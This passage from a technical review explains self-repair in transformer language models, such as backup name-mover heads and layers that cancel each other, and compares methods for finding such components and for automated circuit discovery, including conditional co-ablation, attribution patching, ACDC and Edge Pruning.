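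McDougall and colleagues offer three possible reasons why such heads form. The heads may keep the network from becoming overconfident, since training heavily penalises confident wrong predictions. They may correct early heads that copy words too readily. Or they may offset a bias towards repeating the current token, which arises in networks like GPT-2 that use the same matrix to read tokens in and to score them at the output. The third reason cannot be the whole explanation, because McDougall and colleagues also found copy suppression, though weaker, in Pythia models, which use separate matrices.

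The order in which these behaviours appear supports the idea that the suppressing heads correct early copying. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) traced two groups of heads through the training of a language model with 160 million parameters. One group's copying was already harming the model's answers at step 1,800, but the suppressing heads did not reliably help until step 6,000. We would expect this order if the copying caused the suppression, though the order alone doesn't show that it did.

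Whether copy suppression contributes to self-repair depends on the suppressing head's place in the network as well as its function. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) describes a small network in which the copying head and the suppressing head work in parallel, so the suppressing head cannot receive the copying head's output. It seems to make small adjustments to the result rather than correct the copying head. If the copying head were removed, such a head would keep suppressing, so it would not contribute to self-repair.

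McDougall and colleagues also warn that the reason a head forms may differ from what it mainly does after training. L10H7 could have started by correcting simple copying and later acquired other uses.

### Dropout and damage during training

Backup heads are harder to explain as a side effect, because they take over an ablated component's work instead of just no longer opposing it. McGrath and colleagues point out that protection against ablation seems wasteful, since networks are never ablated in normal use.

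McGrath and colleagues found the Hydra effect in a model that DeepMind had trained without dropout or stochastic depth, a related method that skips whole layers. Together with the results from Pythia, this shows that dropout is not necessary for the effect, though it would provide a reason for it.

Dropout could still strengthen self-repair in networks that do use it. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* suggests, as a hypothesis, that dropout and a general strengthening of the circuit may have added backup name movers during GPT-2 small's fine-tuning. A direct test would train otherwise identical networks with and without dropout and compare how much they self-repair.

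McGrath and colleagues propose another possibility, which they call natural dropout and describe as conjecture. If training updates occasionally break a component by accident, a network that can tolerate the loss will do better during training, even if its backups serve no purpose afterwards. Supporting this would require evidence that components do break this way and that backups develop in response.

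### Iterative inference

Rushing and Nanda discuss a different explanation, which does not require damage during training. Under the iterative inference hypothesis, the residual stream holds a draft of the final prediction, and each layer updates it to reduce the remaining error. Several heads may be able to do the same task. The earliest head to detect that the task is needed does it and signals that it is complete, so later heads do little. If the experimenter ablates the first head, the task is still needed, and a later head does it.

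This would explain why the backup name movers also copy names in ordinary text, and why they attend less to a name that an earlier head has already copied.

Rushing and Nanda found further evidence in heads that respond to their own output. They ran the network, took a head's output and added it to that head's input in a second run. L21H1 in GPT-2 medium then contributed less, and the reduction grew when they added three or five times the original output. The head behaves as if the presence of its output means the task is already done. But other heads contributed more, and some had mixed responses.

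There is also evidence against the iterative inference hypothesis as a description of whole networks. In informal observations, Rushing and Nanda found that later components don't seem to compensate for previous-token heads or induction heads. The network also performs much worse without the S-inhibition heads than without the name movers. Iterative inference may therefore describe how several heads share the task of writing an answer, while earlier steps rely on components that the network cannot easily replace.

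### Layers that correct each other

Something close to iterative correction occurs in many networks even when nothing is ablated. Patrawala and colleagues found that neighbouring layers partly reverse each other in five of seven model families. They measured this with cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite vectors. In these five families, the outputs of neighbouring layers had an average similarity of about −0.2, and as low as −0.4 in some cases. Layers further apart did not oppose each other on average.

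Networks learn to do this during training. In OLMo 7B, an open language model with published training checkpoints, Patrawala and colleagues saw no consistent reversal after 5% of training. The reversal had appeared in the middle layers by 21%, and it then spread and grew stronger.

To test whether one layer really responds to the previous one, researchers varied how much of the previous layer's output reached it in Llama 3.1 8B. The next layer opposed that output more when it was doubled and less when it was reduced, and the relationship was almost linear. With the output removed completely, the similarity became positive in some layers, most strongly in early ones. If the next layer only erased, the similarity would be near zero, because there would be nothing left to erase. A positive value means that the next layer now adds some of what is missing, as a backup would.

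Where neighbouring layers oppose each other, the later layer removes some of what the earlier layer wrote and strengthens other parts. Patrawala and colleagues found this by calculating how the later layer responds to small changes along the main directions of the earlier layer's output. A response of −1 cancels a change completely, 0 leaves it alone and a positive value reinforces it. In these opposing layers, the responses clustered around −1 and around 0.5.

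Patrawala and colleagues suggest that a layer adds several possible features and the next layer removes the unsuitable ones. At the "202" in "1,808,202", for instance, one layer might add features for "hundred", "thousand" and "million", and the next might use the context to remove the wrong ones. They have not tested this interpretation directly. They also considered whether layers overshoot because normalisation removes information about the residual stream's length from their input. This explanation seems insufficient, since the effect persists in Gemma 2 and OLMo 2, which arrange normalisation differently.

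This mechanism cannot explain the backup name movers, because GPT-2 doesn't show the effect. The Phi models are the other exception. Like GPT-2, they use dropout after the attention and MLP layers, which Patrawala and colleagues suggest may be why both lack the effect. If so, dropout would discourage one form of compensation, although one might expect it to encourage compensation.

### Unfamiliar states and ordinary responses

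Ablation can produce combinations of activations that no input would produce. Training does not prepare a network for such states, so Rushing and Nanda warn that some apparent self-repair may be an uninteresting result of putting the network in them. Normalisation is their clearest example, and they expect that researchers may find others.

Corrupted text is a more natural disturbance, since networks encounter typos and missing words. Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, studied how networks reach the right answer despite such errors. They trained small transformers without MLP layers on intact number sequences, such as 2, 4, 6, 8, and then corrupted some of the numbers in new sequences. With 40% of the numbers corrupted, their 10-layer network still gave the right continuation about half the time.

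They traced the recovery by restoring clean activations at individual positions. In the first layer, restoring a corrupted position had about 20 times as much effect as restoring an intact one. By the fourth or fifth layer, restoring intact positions had more effect, and in the last layers almost all of the effect came from restoring the position of the prediction. Garg and Beck saw the same broad shift in pretrained language models with 1 to 32 billion parameters.

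The recovery did not depend on the heads of any one layer. Garg and Beck made four, six or all eight heads in a layer of the small network attend equally to every available position, so those heads could no longer select information. On average across layers, accuracy on corrupted sequences stayed close to its previous level. The useful information had apparently accumulated in the residual stream over several layers.

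These results make it plausible that a network could acquire some tolerance for disturbed activations because it helps with imperfect text, but they don't establish that this tolerance produces backup heads. Garg and Beck regard recovery from corrupted input as related to, but distinct from, self-repair after ablation. They also trained their small networks with 10% dropout, so those networks can't test the dropout explanation.

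The tolerance has limits that matter for ablation, since a large disturbance can produce a response that smaller ones would not predict. Garg and Beck moved activations step by step from their clean values to their corrupted ones, and compared the change in the right answer's logit with a straight-line prediction. For small steps, the prediction worked well whether or not the network recovered. At the full corrupted values, the error was up to eight times as large when the network failed as when it recovered.

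Ahmad and colleagues argue that much compensation comes from opposition already present in the intact network, rather than from a special reaction to damage. A later component opposes an earlier one by a fixed amount for each unit of the earlier component's output. On this account, ablating the earlier component removes both that output and the opposition to it. Their experiment with different doses supports this for most of the units they tracked, which responded in proportion even to small changes within the range between a true and a false statement. Such small changes should not have produced compensation if it arose only in unfamiliar states.

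The idea easily fits copy suppression and erasing neurons, since both subtract from a logit in the intact network. It can also cover backups, but only if "opposition" includes holding back a positive contribution. A name mover would then reduce a backup's attention to "Mary" by an amount that depends on the strength of the name mover's output, and the backup would take over gradually as that output weakened. If the backup instead contributed nothing until the name mover's output was almost gone, the mechanism would need a threshold. Weakening the name movers in small steps, rather than removing them one at a time, could distinguish the two cases.

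## Searching for backups that are silent in the intact network

Gong and colleagues weakened the name movers of GPT-2 small step by step. At each step, they ablated a backup and measured how much further the logit difference fell, which shows how gradually the backups take over.

| Share of the name movers' output removed | Average harm from ablating a backup |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.047 |
| 25% | 0.062 |
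| 50% | 0.076 |
| 75% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 0.104 |

The harm rises by about the same amount at each step, with no sign of a threshold. Ahmad and colleagues found a similar proportional response in seven of the ten heads that their intervention could reach in this circuit, and all seven shifted to offset the change. So these backups already contribute slightly in the intact network, but too little to stand out. A backup that did nothing until the primary component failed would be even harder to find.

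### What intact-network scores leave out

To prove that scores taken one component at a time from the intact network can miss such a backup, Gong and colleagues compare two candidates, a backup B and an irrelevant part N, in a network where a primary component P normally does the job:

logit = base + w × [P + (1 − P) × B]

P is 1 when the primary component is present and 0 when the experimenter ablates it. B and N both have an activation of 1, and ablation sets it to 0. N does not appear in the formula because nothing depends on it. With w = 2, the two candidates compare as follows:

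| | Backup B | Irrelevant part N |
|---|---|---|
| Activation in the intact network | 1 | 1 |
| Change in the logit per small change in activation | 0 | 0 |
| Loss from ablating it with P present | 0 | 0 |
| Loss from ablating it with P removed | 2 | 0 |

The first three rows are identical for B and N, so any score calculated from them is the same for both. B and N differ only in the last row, which can't be measured without removing P. A search for inactive components would also miss B, because B is active the whole time. It is silent only in the sense that the later computation doesn't use its output while P works.

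The proof covers scores that use only these three facts about each component. It does not rule out methods that compare components, examine the weights or use knowledge of the task.

Real backups are easier to find than B, but their ranking still depends heavily on the direction of patching. Vaidvanathan and colleagues found that the four backups that most resemble name movers rank between 4th and 12th by their denoising effects, but between 15th and 128th by their noising effects. Denoising alone is not enough, because it ranks eight of the nine heads that help detect the repeated name below the top 26.

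### The cost of testing combinations

Since removing P exposes B, an experimenter could in principle ablate every combination of components. GPT-2 small has only 144 heads, but they form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 sets of three. Finding a backup that responds only when all three name movers are ablated would mean testing sets of four (the name movers plus the backup), of which there are about 17 million. There are 2¹⁴⁴ sets in total, or about 2 × 10⁴³.

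Vaidvanathan and colleagues conclude that only a full combinatorial or recursive search is guaranteed to account for all interactions, and that such a search is infeasible for current models. They suggest first grouping components with similar functions to reduce the number of combinations.

### Conditional co-ablation

Gong and colleagues make the search manageable by having the experimenter choose a primary set, the components whose backups they want to find. Their method, conditional co-ablation, then has five steps:

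1. Run the intact network and record the logits.
2. Ablate each candidate on its own and record how the logits change.
3. Ablate the whole primary set at once and record the new logits.
4. With the primary set still ablated, ablate each candidate as well and record the further change.
5. Rank the candidates by how much their effect has grown.

For a candidate u and a primary set S, the score is

score(u) = size(effect of u with S removed) − size(effect of u with S present)

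The subtraction gives a score of about zero to any component that is equally important in both conditions, so a high score means that a component becomes more important when the primary set fails.

The size of an effect takes in the whole vocabulary, so the experimenter doesn't have to specify a right answer. If pᵢ is the probability of token i in the intact network and dᵢ is the change in its logit, then

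size = Σ pᵢ × (dᵢ − d̄)²

where d̄ is the average change, weighted by the same probabilities. This is the variance of the logit changes, averaged over prompts. It ignores a change that is the same for every token, which would not affect the predictions.

Suppose "Mary" has a probability of 0.5 and an ablation lowers only its logit, by 2. The average change is −1, and every token's change differs from that average by 1, so the size is 1. If the logit in the earlier example were the logit for "Mary", B would score 1 and N would score 0.

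Scoring n candidates takes 2n + 2 runs over the prompts, or 284 runs for the 141 heads of GPT-2 small outside the primary set. With 48 prompts and one GPU, scoring took about 6 seconds for GPT-2 small and 6 minutes for the 1,024 heads of Llama 3.1 8B.

These runs capture every interaction between a candidate and the primary set, though only as a total. For a candidate u and one primary component s, Gong and colleagues define

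interaction(u, s) = effect(u and s) − effect(u) − effect(s)

This has the opposite sign to the interaction used earlier for noising and denoising. Here, a positive value means that removing both does more damage than the sum of the two single effects.

Once s is gone, the effect of ablating u is effect(u and s) − effect(s). Subtracting u's original effect leaves exactly the interaction. With two primary components, s and t, the result is

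change in u's effect = interaction(u, s) + interaction(u, t) + interaction(u, s, t)

The last term is what remains of the three-way ablation's effect after subtracting all single effects and pairwise interactions. The general proof uses the same cancellation. The joint effect of any set is the sum of all the single effects and interactions within it. Subtracting the primary set's effect from the joint effect of the primary set and u removes every term that doesn't involve u, and subtracting u's own effect then leaves only its interactions with the primary set. There are 7 such interactions for three primary components and 1,023 for ten, but the number of runs stays the same.

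The total can hide interactions that cancel each other. The score can also miss a component whose effect reverses, because it compares only the sizes of effects. Vaidvanathan and colleagues found that noising L11H2 raises the logit difference by 0.36 in the intact network but lowers it by 0.24 once the name movers are gone. The head switches from hurting to helping, but the size of its effect shrinks.

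### Recovering the known backups

The main test uses the name-mover circuit, the only one with a documented list of backups. Gong and colleagues supplied the three name movers as the primary set and checked where the eight known backups ranked among the remaining 141 heads. They report the ROC-AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen head not on the list. It averages 0.5 for a random ranking and is 1 for a perfect one.

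| Score | Name movers | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of single ablation | Present | 0.603 |
| Best gradient-based score (AtP* with GradDrop) | Present | 0.665 |
| Effect of ablation after removing the name movers | Removed | 0.758 |
| Sum of pairwise interactions | Both conditions | 0.927 |
| Conditional co-ablation | Both conditions | 0.941 |
| Ratio of the two effect sizes | Both conditions | 0.984 |

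Comparing the two conditions accounts for most of the improvement, reaching 0.905 even with a plain sum of squared logit changes. Pairwise interactions alone do almost as well as the full method here but need twice as many runs. The ratio does even better but becomes unstable when a head's original effect is close to zero, as it would be for a perfectly dormant backup.

Because only 8 of the 141 heads are backups, a ranking with an ROC-AUC of 0.941 can still place many other heads near the top. The top eight heads include four of the known backups, and the top 20 include about six. Some of the mismatch may arise because the list of known backups was not based on growth. Vaidvanathan and colleagues found that L9H0 and L10H1, like L10H10, have about the same noising effect with or without the name movers, so a method that looks for growth is unlikely to rank them highly.

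Attribution scores from the intact network reach 0.665 at best, but other measurements of the intact network do much better. Co-activation, which here measures how closely the strength of a head's output tracks that of the name movers across prompts, reaches 0.93, and attention to the right name reaches 0.96. Neither result contradicts the proof, because co-activation compares heads with name movers that are already known, and the attention score relies on knowing what a name mover does.

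Co-activation also scores higher because all eight backups are in the last three layers. Among heads in those layers alone, its ROC-AUC falls to 0.776, while conditional co-ablation still reaches 0.909.

The test is somewhat circular, because the original list also came from removing the name movers. Gong and colleagues therefore compiled a second list using only the intact network. It contains five heads that attend to the right name and can copy names, but contribute little to the answer. Conditional co-ablation scored 0.983 at recovering these heads, compared with 0.444 for single ablation and 0.955 for co-activation.

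### Removing the wrong heads

How well the ranking picks out the backups depends on which heads the experimenter removes, not just on how much damage their removal does. To test whether damage alone was enough, Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for those most similar to the name movers in depth, damage to the task and overall change in the output. When they used the 16 best matches as primary sets, the average ROC-AUC was about 0.40, which is worse than chance.

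Other heads from the same circuit were also poor substitutes. Removing the S-inhibition heads gave 0.688, and removing the induction heads gave 0.359.

The primary set doesn't have to be complete, however. The result was 0.94 with one name mover and 0.97 with two. Adding unrelated heads to the full set did more harm than leaving name movers out, lowering the result to 0.92 with one extra head and 0.74 with four. An experimenter who is unsure whether a component belongs in the set may therefore do better to leave it out.

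Normalisation could also have produced the signal, because removing the name movers rescales everything that remains. Freezing the normalisation factors at their intact-run values raised the ROC-AUC to 0.983, which suggests that rescaling had been obscuring the signal rather than producing it. With the factors frozen, the backups kept about 81% of their growth, while the average growth of the other heads fell from about zero to below zero.

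### Testing whether the selected heads matter

A ranking that resembles the published list doesn't prove that the selected heads carry the repair. Gong and colleagues ran three further tests on the top eight heads from each method:

- **Freezing:** After removing the name movers, they froze the selected heads, as they had done with the known backups, and recorded the further fall in the logit difference.
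- **Completion:** They added the selected heads to a circuit that lacked backups, then removed the name movers from both the circuit and the full network. Incompleteness is the gap between the two resulting drops in the logit difference.
- **Knockout:** They removed the name movers and the selected heads together, and compared the logit difference on each prompt with the result of removing the name movers and the eight known backups.

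| How the eight heads were chosen | Known backups among them | Loss from freezing | Incompleteness | Distance from known knockout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published list | 8 | 0.57 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Conditional co-ablation | 4 | 0.90 | 0.24 | 0.99 |
| Effect after removal only | 1 | 0.03 | 0.18 | 1.71 |
| Co-activation | 3 | 1.97 | 0.40 | 1.79 |
| AtP* with GradDrop | 0 | 1.36 | 0.31 | 2.70 |
| Random | 0.25 on average | 0.27 | 0.50 | 1.24 |

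Freezing the heads chosen by conditional co-ablation caused a loss of 0.90, compared with 0.27 for random heads, so the network relies on their response. But freezing those chosen by AtP* caused an even larger loss, although none of them is a known backup. A large loss therefore doesn't show that a method has found the backups.

The completion test has a similar weakness, because the wrong heads can score well on it. The circuit's incompleteness was 0.47 without added heads, and adding the heads chosen by conditional co-ablation halved it to 0.24. Adding heads chosen only by their effect after the removal lowered it further, to 0.18, even though seven of those eight heads are not known backups. Removing that set also disturbed predictions on unrelated text more than three times as much.

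Knocking out the heads found by conditional co-ablation matches knocking out the known backups less closely than Gong and colleagues describe. The results typically differ by 0.99 per prompt, which is large given that knocking out the known backups lowers the average logit difference by only 1.30. For random heads, the typical difference is 1.24. Conditional co-ablation does better than most of the alternatives, but its heads are not interchangeable with the published ones.

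### Other mechanisms and models

For circuits without a list of backups, Gong and colleagues measured repair directly. They ablated a primary set, froze one candidate at a time and recorded the further loss. They then compared the ranking of the candidates by this loss with the candidates' conditional co-ablation scores from separate prompts.

| Primary set | Average rank correlation with measured repair |
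|---|---|
| Name movers | 0.204 |
| Induction heads | 0.193 |
| S-inhibition heads | 0.066 |
| Duplicate-token heads | 0.030 |
| Mean | 0.123 |

The correlation was positive in 11 of the 12 combinations of primary set and prompt form, and the 95% interval for the mean is 0.047 to 0.201. So the relationship is probably real, but it is too weak to predict how much repair a particular head provides. Even for the name movers, the score is much better at identifying the known backups than at ranking all heads by how much they repair.

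Tests on eight other models, with up to 8 billion parameters, provide weaker evidence about backups. Gong and colleagues removed four induction heads and ten further heads, and measured how badly each model then continued repeated sequences. The heads selected by conditional co-ablation did more damage than random heads in every model, by an average factor of 6.70. But the heads selected by applying AtP* to the intact networks averaged 6.86. The test measures total damage, so heads that were important from the start also score highly.

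The biggest practical limitation is that the experimenter must already know which components are primary. If backups fully compensate for a primary component, ordinary ablation may have missed that component too, though comparing direct and total effects could provide a starting point.

The weights might also help narrow the search. Ahmad and colleagues measured how closely the direction in which a neuron writes matches the directions that later units read. Across 81 later units, this match had a rank correlation of 0.73 with how strongly the units responded to changes in the neuron. But the match doesn't predict whether a unit will compensate or make the damage worse, and it covers only direct connections. It also correlated about equally well with the units' effects in the intact network, so it is not a specific test for backups.

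### Gradient methods and their corrections

Even one ablation per component can be too expensive. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, calculate that a 70-billion-parameter model has 2.7 billion neuron activations on a 1,024-token prompt. Attribution patching, or AtP, estimates all their noising effects at once from gradients, which measure how the output responds to very small changes:

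estimated effect = (corrupted activation − clean activation) × gradient

This takes two ordinary runs and one backward pass to compute the gradients. The estimate assumes that the output changes at a constant rate between the clean activation and the corrupted one.

That assumption often fails for attention. When a head directs nearly all its attention to one position, a small change in its query has almost no effect, but a large change can redirect the attention completely. Kramár and colleagues correct for this by recalculating the attention weights exactly and using gradients only for the rest of the network.

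With self-repair, a small error in estimating a later layer's response can also cause a large relative error in the estimated total effect. Suppose a component has a direct effect of 1.00 and one later layer responds with −0.95, so the total effect is 0.05. If the estimated response is 5% too strong, at −0.9975, the estimated total is 0.0025, or one-twentieth of the true value.

GradDrop, the second correction in AtP*, repeats the backward pass once for each layer, with that layer's gradient blocked. In the example, the pass that blocks the compensating layer gives 1.00, the pass that blocks the component's own layer gives 0, and the other ten each give 0.0025. The method adds up the absolute values and divides by 11, one less than the number of layers, to get 0.093. This estimate is well above the actual value of 0.05, but it ranks the component high enough for the experimenter to check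 it with real patching.

In one test, Kramár and colleagues looked at the three neurons whose rankings GradDrop corrected most. Two had direct effects about 5 and 12 times their total effects, as expected if later layers cancelled most of their contribution. The third had no direct effect, so the error in its ranking must have had a different cause. Averaging over many prompts reduces the benefit of GradDrop, because the cancellation tends to vary from prompt to prompt.

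AtP* estimates the effect of patching one component in the intact network, which is zero for a perfectly dormant backup. It was not designed to find such backups. Kramár and colleagues also patch random subsets of the remaining components to check whether the method has missed anything important. That check assumes that effects roughly add up, and patching a dormant backup still has no effect if the subset leaves its primary component intact.

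Gradients become much more useful when the experimenter compares the network before and after removing the primary set. Gong and colleagues found that this comparison raised the ROC-AUC of ordinary AtP from 0.650 to 0.911 and that of AtP* from 0.665 to 0.938, almost as high as that of conditional co-ablation. For large networks, the AtP comparison may be the better choice because the number of passes it needs doesn't grow with the number of components.

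However, these gradients measure effects only on a chosen answer. In a simulation, Gong and colleagues varied the share of the backups' effect that fell on that answer. As the share dropped from 90% to 10%, the ROC-AUC of gradients taken after the removal fell from 0.95 to 0.59, while that of conditional co-ablation stayed at about 0.90.

Compensation inside an attention head calls for a different correction. Edin and colleagues show that the gradient for the attention score of position j is

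gradientⱼ = sⱼ × Σ sₖ × (gⱼ − gₖ)

where s is the attention weight of a position, g is the effect of that weight on the output, and the sum runs over all other positions k. Suppose that two positions hold the same useful information (g = 1) and have weights of 0.49 each, while a third is useless (g = 0) and has a weight of 0.02. The two useful positions cancel out in the formula, which leaves a gradient of only 0.49 × 0.02 = 0.0098 for either one. Lowering one score mostly shifts attention to the other useful position.

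Edin and colleagues correct for this by flattening the attention weights during the backward pass. In this example, their setting changes the weights to about 0.45, 0.45 and 0.09, and the formula then gives 0.042. They also freeze normalisation and halve the gradient wherever the network multiplies two quantities that depend on the same input, since ordinary gradients count that input twice.

The combined method averaged 2.13 on a benchmark for finding circuits, compared with 1.56 for the best earlier method tested on every task. The two methods performed about equally well on a second measure, which ignores whether a component helps or harms.

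The correction assumes that an earlier change affects all the matching attention scores together. Edin and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption may be false and that whether to estimate a joint or a single effect depends on the question. Their method also addresses positions that are useful at the same time, so it corrects for redundancy rather than searching for dormant heads.

### Removing whole groups

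Ablating a suspected group of components together can show how much the group matters, but not which members are backups. Ye (2026), in *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, trained ten small transformers to sort numbers and looked for components with large gradients but small single-ablation effects. Removing one of these components lowered accuracy by an average of 3.1 percentage points, while removing all of them from a network lowered it by 43.8 points.

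Ye describes this as 14 times the damage that individual results predict, but that figure compares the joint damage with the average single effect, not the sum. The ten networks had 35 such heads, or 3.5 each on average, so the single effects would add up to about 11 points per network, and the joint damage would be roughly four times as large. The results also varied widely between networks. In one, the average single drop was 9 points and the joint drop was only 14.

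Ye concludes that gradients overstate the importance of these components. In the sorting networks, the rank correlation between gradient size and single-ablation effect was 0.27, compared with 0.72 in networks trained to reverse sequences. But the joint ablation suggests that the correlation is low partly because single ablation understates the importance of components that can compensate for each other. The gradients in this experiment measure sensitivity to changes in the weights, so the results don't directly test attribution patching.

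Researchers can use co-activation to propose groups of heads without knowing what the heads do. Xu (2026), in *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, grouped heads that tend to attend to the same inputs, then ablated each group and compared the damage with that caused by ablating random groups of the same size. In OLMo 1B, ablating a group of ten heads raised the prediction error on ordinary text by 1.44, while ablating random groups slightly lowered it.

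The same approach failed in OLMoE, a model that sends each token through a few of its many subnetworks. Xu found a group of 22 heads with a clear statistical signal, but removing the group improved the predictions. Heads can be active together without helping the output, so co-activation can only suggest candidates for ablation.

In Pythia 1B, removing a group of nine heads lowered the correct token's logit by 3.00 but raised the prediction error by only 0.05. Xu interprets this as later components partly reconstructing what the group had contributed. A simpler possibility is that all the logits fell by a similar amount, which would also leave the error almost unchanged. The group does matter, since accuracy fell from 27.9% to 21.1%, but a large drop in the logit with little change in error isn't good evidence of backups.

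Ablating more heads can do less damage. Vaidvanathan and colleagues found that noising the 26 heads of the indirect-object circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, while noising all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The 118 heads outside the circuit explain the difference. They help the network when the circuit is intact, and noising them lowers the logit difference by 1.44. Once the circuit has been noised, they push the network towards the wrong name, so noising them as well raises the logit difference by 1.08.

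## Combining noising and denoising in automated circuit discovery

Researchers can test GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads one at a time, but a circuit map also has to show how the components connect. The model has 32,923 connections, counting each head's query, key and value inputs separately. Automated methods start with the whole network and prune the connections, or edges, that the behaviour doesn't seem to need. Pruning an edge usually means replacing its value with the sender's activation from the corrupted run. Most of these methods therefore noise one connection at a time, and they tend to miss the same parts of a circuit that noising does.

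### Three ways to prune a network

The best-known greedy search is ACDC, short for Automatic Circuit Discovery, which Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*. It measures damage as KL divergence, which is 0 when two sets of predicted probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. The search works as follows:

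1. Start at the output and move back towards the input, one component at a time.
2. At each component, pick one incoming edge and replace its value with the corrupted-run value.
3. If the KL divergence from the full network rises by less than a chosen threshold, leave the edge pruned for the rest of the search. Otherwise, restore it.
4. Repeat for the next edge.

On the indirect-object task, one ACDC run found nine heads, all of them in the published circuit, but no negative name movers or previous-token heads. With a much lower threshold, ACDC kept 443 edges and found heads of both classes, along with many heads that the published circuit doesn't include. ACDC also recovered the published edges better with KL divergence (ROC-AUC 0.87) than with the logit difference (0.59).

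Gradient estimates are much faster. Edge attribution patching (EAP), which Syed, Rager and Conmy proposed in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023), applies the attribution patching formula to edges instead of components. It ranks all edges by the absolute size of their estimated effects and keeps the top k. As with components, the number of passes doesn't grow with the number of edges. EAP can't use KL divergence in the intact network, because the divergence is at its minimum of 0 there and every gradient is therefore zero.

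EAP's estimates are rough. In a small model that completes Python documentation, they explained only 27% of the variance in the real patching effects. EAP still recovered published circuits better than ACDC on two of three tasks. Bayat Makou and colleagues say this is because the ranking of edges matters more than the exact size of their effects.

Learned masks treat pruning as an optimisation problem. In *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024) give each edge a mask z between 0 and 1:

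value carried = z × sender's current output + (1 − z) × sender's corrupted-run output

Gradient descent adjusts all the masks together to keep the predictions close to the full network's while pruning a target share of the edges, called the sparsity. At the end, the method rounds each mask to 0 or 1.

Bhaskar and colleagues compared the three methods on indirect-object prompts with 96.6% of edges pruned. A lower KL divergence means a more faithful map.

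| Method | KL divergence, 200 prompts | Time | KL divergence, 100,000 prompts | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.92 | 5.2 hours | Not run | |
| EAP | 3.47 | 21 seconds | 3.78 | 3.4 hours |
| Edge Pruning | 0.25 | 46 minutes | 0.20 | 51 minutes |

For comparison, choosing at random between the two names gives a divergence of 0.69. Edge Pruning also worked on CodeLlama-13B, a language model for code with 3.9 million edges. A circuit of 1,041 edges evaluated true-or-false expressions with 79% accuracy, compared with 82% for the full model. Finding it took about 35 hours on 32 GPUs.

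### What each method does at an OR gate

Suppose that component B works if it receives a clean input from either A1 or A2. A greedy search that tests A1 first goes like this:

| Step | Edge from A1 | Edge from A2 | B | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Clean | Clean | Works | |
| Test A1 | Corrupted | Clean | Works | Prune A1 |
| Test A2 | Corrupted | Corrupted | Fails | Keep A2 |

Pruning the first edge leaves the circuit's performance unchanged, but then pruning the second destroys it, so the search keeps the second edge. If the search tests A2 first, it keeps A1 instead. With ten interchangeable inputs, it would prune nine and keep whichever it tested last.

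Conmy and colleagues showed this themselves in a toy transformer. By default, ACDC tests edges from later layers before edges from earlier ones, so when inputs are interchangeable it tends to keep the earliest. They also found that testing each layer's heads in ascending order gave better maps of a two-layer transformer that continues repeated sequences.

EAP finds neither input edge of an OR gate in the toy transformer described earlier. The gate computes 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where x is the sum of the two inputs. When both inputs are clean, x is 2 and the function is flat, so the gradient is 0 and both edges score 0. An AND gate computes ReLU(x − 1), whose slope there is 1, so EAP finds both of its edges. When both inputs are corrupted, x is 0 and the slopes are reversed, 1 for OR and 0 for AND.

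A variant called EAP-IG averages the gradient over several points between the corrupted and clean inputs. If both inputs of this OR gate rise together from 0 to 1, the output rises for the first half and then stays flat, so each edge would score about half instead of zero. According to Bayat Makou and colleagues, EAP-IG is generally the strongest automated method on MIB, a benchmark for circuit discovery.

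Learned masks usually keep one edge of an OR gate, because keeping a second would make the map less sparse without improving the predictions. The masks' starting values determine which edge survives. Bhaskar and colleagues ran Edge Pruning from 12 random starting points on each of three tasks and got maps of nearly the same size and faithfulness. Two maps from the same task typically shared 50% to 70% of the edges that appeared in at least one of them, so two equally large maps would have about 67% to 82% of their edges in common. Bhaskar and colleagues suggest that redundancy could explain the differences, but the differences could also arise if many edges matter too little for the method to rank reliably.

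Combining methods doesn't necessarily help. Syed and colleagues recommend running EAP first and then ACDC on what remains, and *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (2025) also combines gradient scores with pruning. If the gradient step discards both edges of an OR gate, a later step that only prunes can't restore them.

### Faithfulness, completeness and sparsity

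Chen and colleagues define a gate as a receiving component and the edges that enter it. Noising finds all the edges of AND gates, denoising finds all the edges of OR gates, and each method finds all the edges of additive gates. They then work out how many edges of each gate a map must include.

| Gate | Edges needed for faithfulness | Edges needed for their completeness test |
|---|---|---|
| AND | All | One |
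| OR | One | All |
| Additive | All | All |

To test faithfulness, the experimenter corrupts everything outside the map. An AND gate then works only if the map contains all its inputs, while an OR gate needs just one. The completeness test does the opposite, corrupting the edges on the map and leaving the rest of the network intact:

completeness = distance between the network without the map and the full network

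A higher score is better because it means little outside the map can still do the task. Corrupting one input disables an AND gate, but disabling an OR gate requires corrupting every input.

The usual methods leave out alternative pathways because they are designed to find the sparsest map that remains faithful, and the second edge of an OR gate reduces sparsity without improving faithfulness. Adding that edge improves completeness, but if the number of edges is fixed, another edge must be removed.

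Wang and colleagues' completeness test is stricter because it requires the circuit to respond as the network does when any set of components is removed. Chen and colleagues consider it unreliable because an experimenter can sample only a few sets. In their comparison, completeness scores based on 30 random sets had standard deviations of 0.6 to 0.7 for circuits found by existing methods, compared with 0.08 to 0.13 for the removal test.

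The removal test is more stable partly because it is simpler. A map with only one input of an AND gate can pass it, even though the map lacks the other input the gate needs. The two tests can therefore give different results for the same map, and a high removal score doesn't show that the map responds to damage as the network does.

### Running both directions and sorting the edges

The procedure that Chen and colleagues propose works with any of the three methods:

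1. Build one list of edges by noising.
2. Build a second list of about the same length by denoising.
3. Sort the edges as described earlier: AND if only noising finds them, OR if only denoising does, and additive if both do.

To produce a single map, they add the two changes in KL divergence at each step of ACDC, add the two gradient scores in EAP, or average the two sets of masks in Edge Pruning. Optimising one set of masks for both directions at once can make the gradients interfere with each other. Combining the two directions at most doubles the computation.

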